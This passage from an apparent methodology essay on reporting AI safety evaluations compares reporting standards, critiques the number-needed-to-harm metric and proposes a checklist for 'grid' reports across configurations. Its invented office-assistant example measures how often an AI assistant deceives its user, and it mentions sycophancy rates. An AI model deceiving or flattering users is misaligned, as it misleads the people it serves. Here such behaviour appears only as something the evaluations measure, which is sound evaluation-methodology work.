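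| | International Network | STREAM | Audit Cards | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configurations tried | Record of settings tried and discarded | Results under alternative conditions | Left to technical guidance | Flags set-ups that differ between published scores |
| Repeats | Several per test item, with the number recorded | Number of runs | Left to technical guidance | Not part of the reproducibility check |
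| Uncertainty | Standard errors or intervals | Uncertainty measures | General limitations | Flags gaps above 5%, ignoring sampling error |
| Elicitation history | Each change, its reason and its effect | Techniques used | Evaluators' access, time and computing power | Flags missing settings |
| Access to outputs | Keep full logs, including the judge's | At least one example question and answer | A route for outside corrections | Links scores to run records |

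The International Network asks for the most detail about abandoned attempts. This detail is meant to help others judge whether the final set-up is a fair test, so the discarded settings are background to one reported result. That suits capability tests, but in a propensity test, a discarded wording that produced deception in 25% of runs is itself a result.

The same document advises evaluators to tune prompts on 70% to 80% of the test items and report results only on the rest. With ten office tasks, that would leave two or three to report. An evaluator who fixes every option in advance and tunes nothing can report all ten.

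STREAM comes closest to asking for a grid, because one criterion covers results under alternative conditions. McCaslin and colleagues also show why reports should explain changes to a benchmark. OpenAI's report on its o3 model used an open-ended version of a multiple-choice laboratory benchmark, to make it harder and more realistic. This may well have improved the test, but a change of format can move scores by many points, so readers can't compare the result with earlier ones unless they know the format changed.

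STREAM counts only information in the model report itself. By that rule, an evaluator who puts 64 rates in an online data file and one in the report has reported one rate. The report should contain at least the plot, the range and the number of configurations they cover.

### Two proposals close to grid reporting

Crainic and colleagues propose a Prompt Specification Reporting Standard for research that uses language models because, they say, researchers don't disclose the six choices that their study varied, from the persona to the temperature. Stating these choices tells readers which specification produced a result, but readers also need to know what the other specifications gave. Their own study reports the share of specifications with results in the same direction and compares it with a threshold of about 49%, derived from shuffled data.

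Gringras intends developers to include the scorecard described in "Plotting the results of every specification" in their model reports. The March 2026 version has a "methodology stamp" as well as the table of benchmarks by configurations and the number of cases per extra failure. The stamp records whether the evaluator registered a plan, hid the configuration from the graders, checked the grading and ran a specification curve.

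The table works well with four configurations, but the office-agent grid would need 64 columns. A larger grid needs a plot and a data file instead, with the most important configurations listed in the report.

An evaluator could tick the stamp's box for a specification curve after varying only the scoring of one set of responses, as in Gringras's own main curve. The stamp would be more informative if it listed the number of configurations and the number of scoring rules separately.

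### When the number needed to harm misleads

The scorecard's number of cases per extra failure is a measure from medicine called the number needed to harm:

1 / |failure rate in the new configuration − failure rate in the baseline|.

For map-reduce's loss of 7.3 points, the number is about 14, and the 95% interval for the loss corresponds to about 12 to 16 cases. Here the number is easy to understand and reasonably precise.

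The number needed to harm becomes unstable when the effect is close to zero. In the March version, ReAct lowered the pooled safe rate by 0.7 percentage points and the multi-agent set-up lowered it by 0.6, which gives 143 and 167 cases. A loss of 0.1 points would give 1,000 cases, and with no difference the number is undefined.

The interval for the number needed to harm can also stop making sense. Suppose the invented office assistant deceives its user in 10% of runs with JSON tools and 11% with plain text, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −2 to +4 points. The number needed to harm is 100, but converting the ends of the interval gives 50 and 25, so the estimate falls outside the apparent range. The data are compatible with anything from one extra deception in every 25 runs with plain text, through no effect, to one fewer in every 50.

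The formula also takes the absolute value of the difference, so it loses the direction of the change. Map-reduce made Llama 4 less sycophantic by 18.8 points, but the formula turns that improvement into a "number needed to harm" of about 5.

Two of these numbers are comparable only if they cover the same tests. For Mistral Large 2, Gringras gives 31 for ordinary map-reduce, based on four benchmarks, and 25 for a version that keeps the answer options, based on only the two benchmarks where map-reduce did the most damage. Because of this difference, the fix seems to make things worse, even though it recovers 73% of the loss according to the same table.

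Reporting extra failures per 1,000 tasks, with a sign and an interval, avoids most of these problems. Map-reduce causes 73 extra unsafe responses per 1,000 (64 to 81). In the invented example, plain-text tools cause 10 extra deceptions per 1,000 (−20 to +40), and the interval shows that they could increase or decrease deception.

### A minimum list for a grid report

The list below combines the existing standards with items that a grid makes necessary. "Added" marks a requirement that goes beyond those standards.

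The last column fills in the list for the eight invented configurations from "Plotting the results of every specification", with a few more invented details. All eight have the same options for three of the six factors, so the claim doesn't cover the full grid.

| Item | Origin | Invented office-agent report |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and limit | International Network, STREAM | How often the assistant deceives a named user in short tasks when it has a reason to; limit 12% |
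| Model version and run dates | International Network, STREAM; dates added | provider/model-2026-09-01; 3–4 November 2026 |
| Choices varied, fixed and dropped, with reasons | Added | Varied: wording, tool format, reasoning budget. Fixed by the claim: reason, context, user |
| Configurations admissible, run and failed | Added | 8 admissible, 8 run, 0 failed |
| Repeats per configuration and stopping rule | International Network, STREAM; stopping rule added | 50 each, fixed in advance; 400 transcripts |
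| Result of every specification | Gringras for configurations; scoring rules added | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 24 and 30% under the main scoring rule; 24 other rates in the data file |
| Headline result and its rank | Added | 2%, second lowest of eight |
| Intervals, and the spread expected by chance | International Network, STREAM; chance spread added | Headline interval 0–10%; chance alone would give a top rate of 30% or more about once in 1,000 grids |
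| Worst configuration, run again | Added | Second paraphrase, JSON, high budget: 30% at first, 26% in 50 fresh runs |
| Scoring rules and a check by people | International Network, STREAM | Two judges, two thresholds; people agreed with the main judge on 54 of 60 transcripts |
| Settings tried before the main run | International Network | Three unscored pilot runs per configuration; no changes afterwards |
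| Registered plan and deviations | Gringras for the plan; deviations added | Registered 1 November 2026; no deviations |
| Outputs available and withheld | Added | All verdicts; transcripts for seven of ten tasks |
| Evaluator and conflicts of interest | Audit Cards | The developer's own staff |

This list shows the spread of rates. It also shows that the worst configuration stayed above the limit in fresh runs and that the developer tested its own product.

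For the outputs, *ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia) gives a useful checklist for systems that make several model calls. Reproducing a result can require the prompts, the judge's configuration, the retrieved documents and the intermediate steps, as well as the model and the test data.

### The list applied to a published study

Gringras designed the scaffold study to compare configurations and had thought about reporting, which makes it a favourable case. The verdicts below cover what the study reports, not the quality of the experiment.

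| Item | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and limit | Met | Registered hypotheses and a two-point margin |
| Model version and run dates | Partly met | Names every model, but `mistral-large-latest` and `deepseek-chat` have no date |
| Choices varied, fixed and dropped | Partly met | Lists 29 choices but gives no reason for the much smaller curve |
| Configurations run and failed | Met | Gives the exclusions and Gemini's missing results |
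| Repeats and stopping rule | Met | One response per question in each configuration |
| Result of every specification | Met | Shows results by benchmark, model and configuration, and plots the curve |
| Headline result and its rank | Partly met | Registered the main comparison but had to replace the planned statistical model |
| Intervals and chance spread | Partly met | Intervals omit variation between repeated runs |
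| Worst configuration, run again | Not met | The main experiment asked each question only once per configuration |
| Scoring rules and a check by people | Partly met | A second judge model regraded a sample of refusals |
| Settings tried before the main run | Partly met | Publishes small trials of the review instructions but discarded an early software pilot |
| Registered plan and deviations | Met | Includes an addendum and a log of changes |
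| Outputs available and withheld | Partly met | The March version linked to the code but offered the prompts on request |
| Evaluator and conflicts of interest | Met | Discloses that Opus 4.6 helped build the software that tested it |

Some of the gaps would be easy to close. Gringras could upload the prompts and explain in a paragraph why the curve shrank. Measuring the variation between repeats and confirming the worst result would require new runs.

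STREAM gives one point for each criterion a report satisfies and half a point for partial compliance. The study would get 9.5 out of 14 by this scoring. The rows are more useful than the total, because a study that hid half of its configurations could get the same total.

### How much evaluators report now

Reuel and colleagues examined published results for 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, and 96.5% lacked at least one of the settings needed to rerun the test. Of these combinations, 95.6% omitted the maximum output length and 93.9% omitted the temperature. Results for agent benchmarks always omitted the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent.

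These figures probably overstate how much evaluators leave out. Some of the data comes from leaderboards, which may omit settings that the original paper reports. Some current models also don't accept a temperature setting, so a blank may mean there was no temperature to set.

For 180 model-benchmark pairs, both the developer and an outside party had published results. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained 0.0%.

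Staufer and colleagues found similar gaps in 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, which averaged 0.86 out of 2 for thoroughness. Only seven described the evaluators' access or resources, and only three covered matters such as how the organisation chose them or what conflicts of interest they had. All 20 reports came out before STREAM, so they can't show whether it has helped.

*Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) identified almost 300 papers from three leading conferences that used language models to automate programming tasks. It found that these papers rarely explained systematically how the researchers had built and refined their prompts.

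### Who should bear the cost

More reporting takes time that small evaluators may not have. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that it could detract from the evaluation itself. Reuel and colleagues argue that forms filled in by hand duplicate work and are not widely used, so their system collects information from existing records. The International Network does not say which practices an evaluator with few resources should put first.

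Leaving out the set-up also makes scores hard to compare across reports. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which different organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them. Some of those differences will be due to chance. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two identical tests will differ by more than five points over 40% of the time. Without the settings and the number of repeats, a reader can't tell whether a difference comes from chance or from the set-up.

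Much of the list takes little work to report because the evaluator already has the information in a plan or a log. McCaslin and colleagues wrote example answers for their own criteria and found that many took only a few sentences. The items that take the most work or money are extra configurations, fresh runs, grading by people and checking transcripts before release.

A small evaluator can therefore report honestly on a small test. Someone with $20 for the office-agent example can run one configuration 50 times and, at no extra cost, write "1 of 64 configurations run" so that readers don't treat the rate as typical. If time is short, the most useful items to report are probably the number of configurations run, the number of repeats and the settings tried beforehand, because readers can't work these out from the headline rate.

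Large developers have a weaker case for leaving things out. The eight configurations in the filled-in report cost $160 to run, compared with $20 for one. If a developer published only a single rate and three customers each had to run all eight configurations themselves, the customers would spend a total of $480 on results the developer could have provided for an extra $140.
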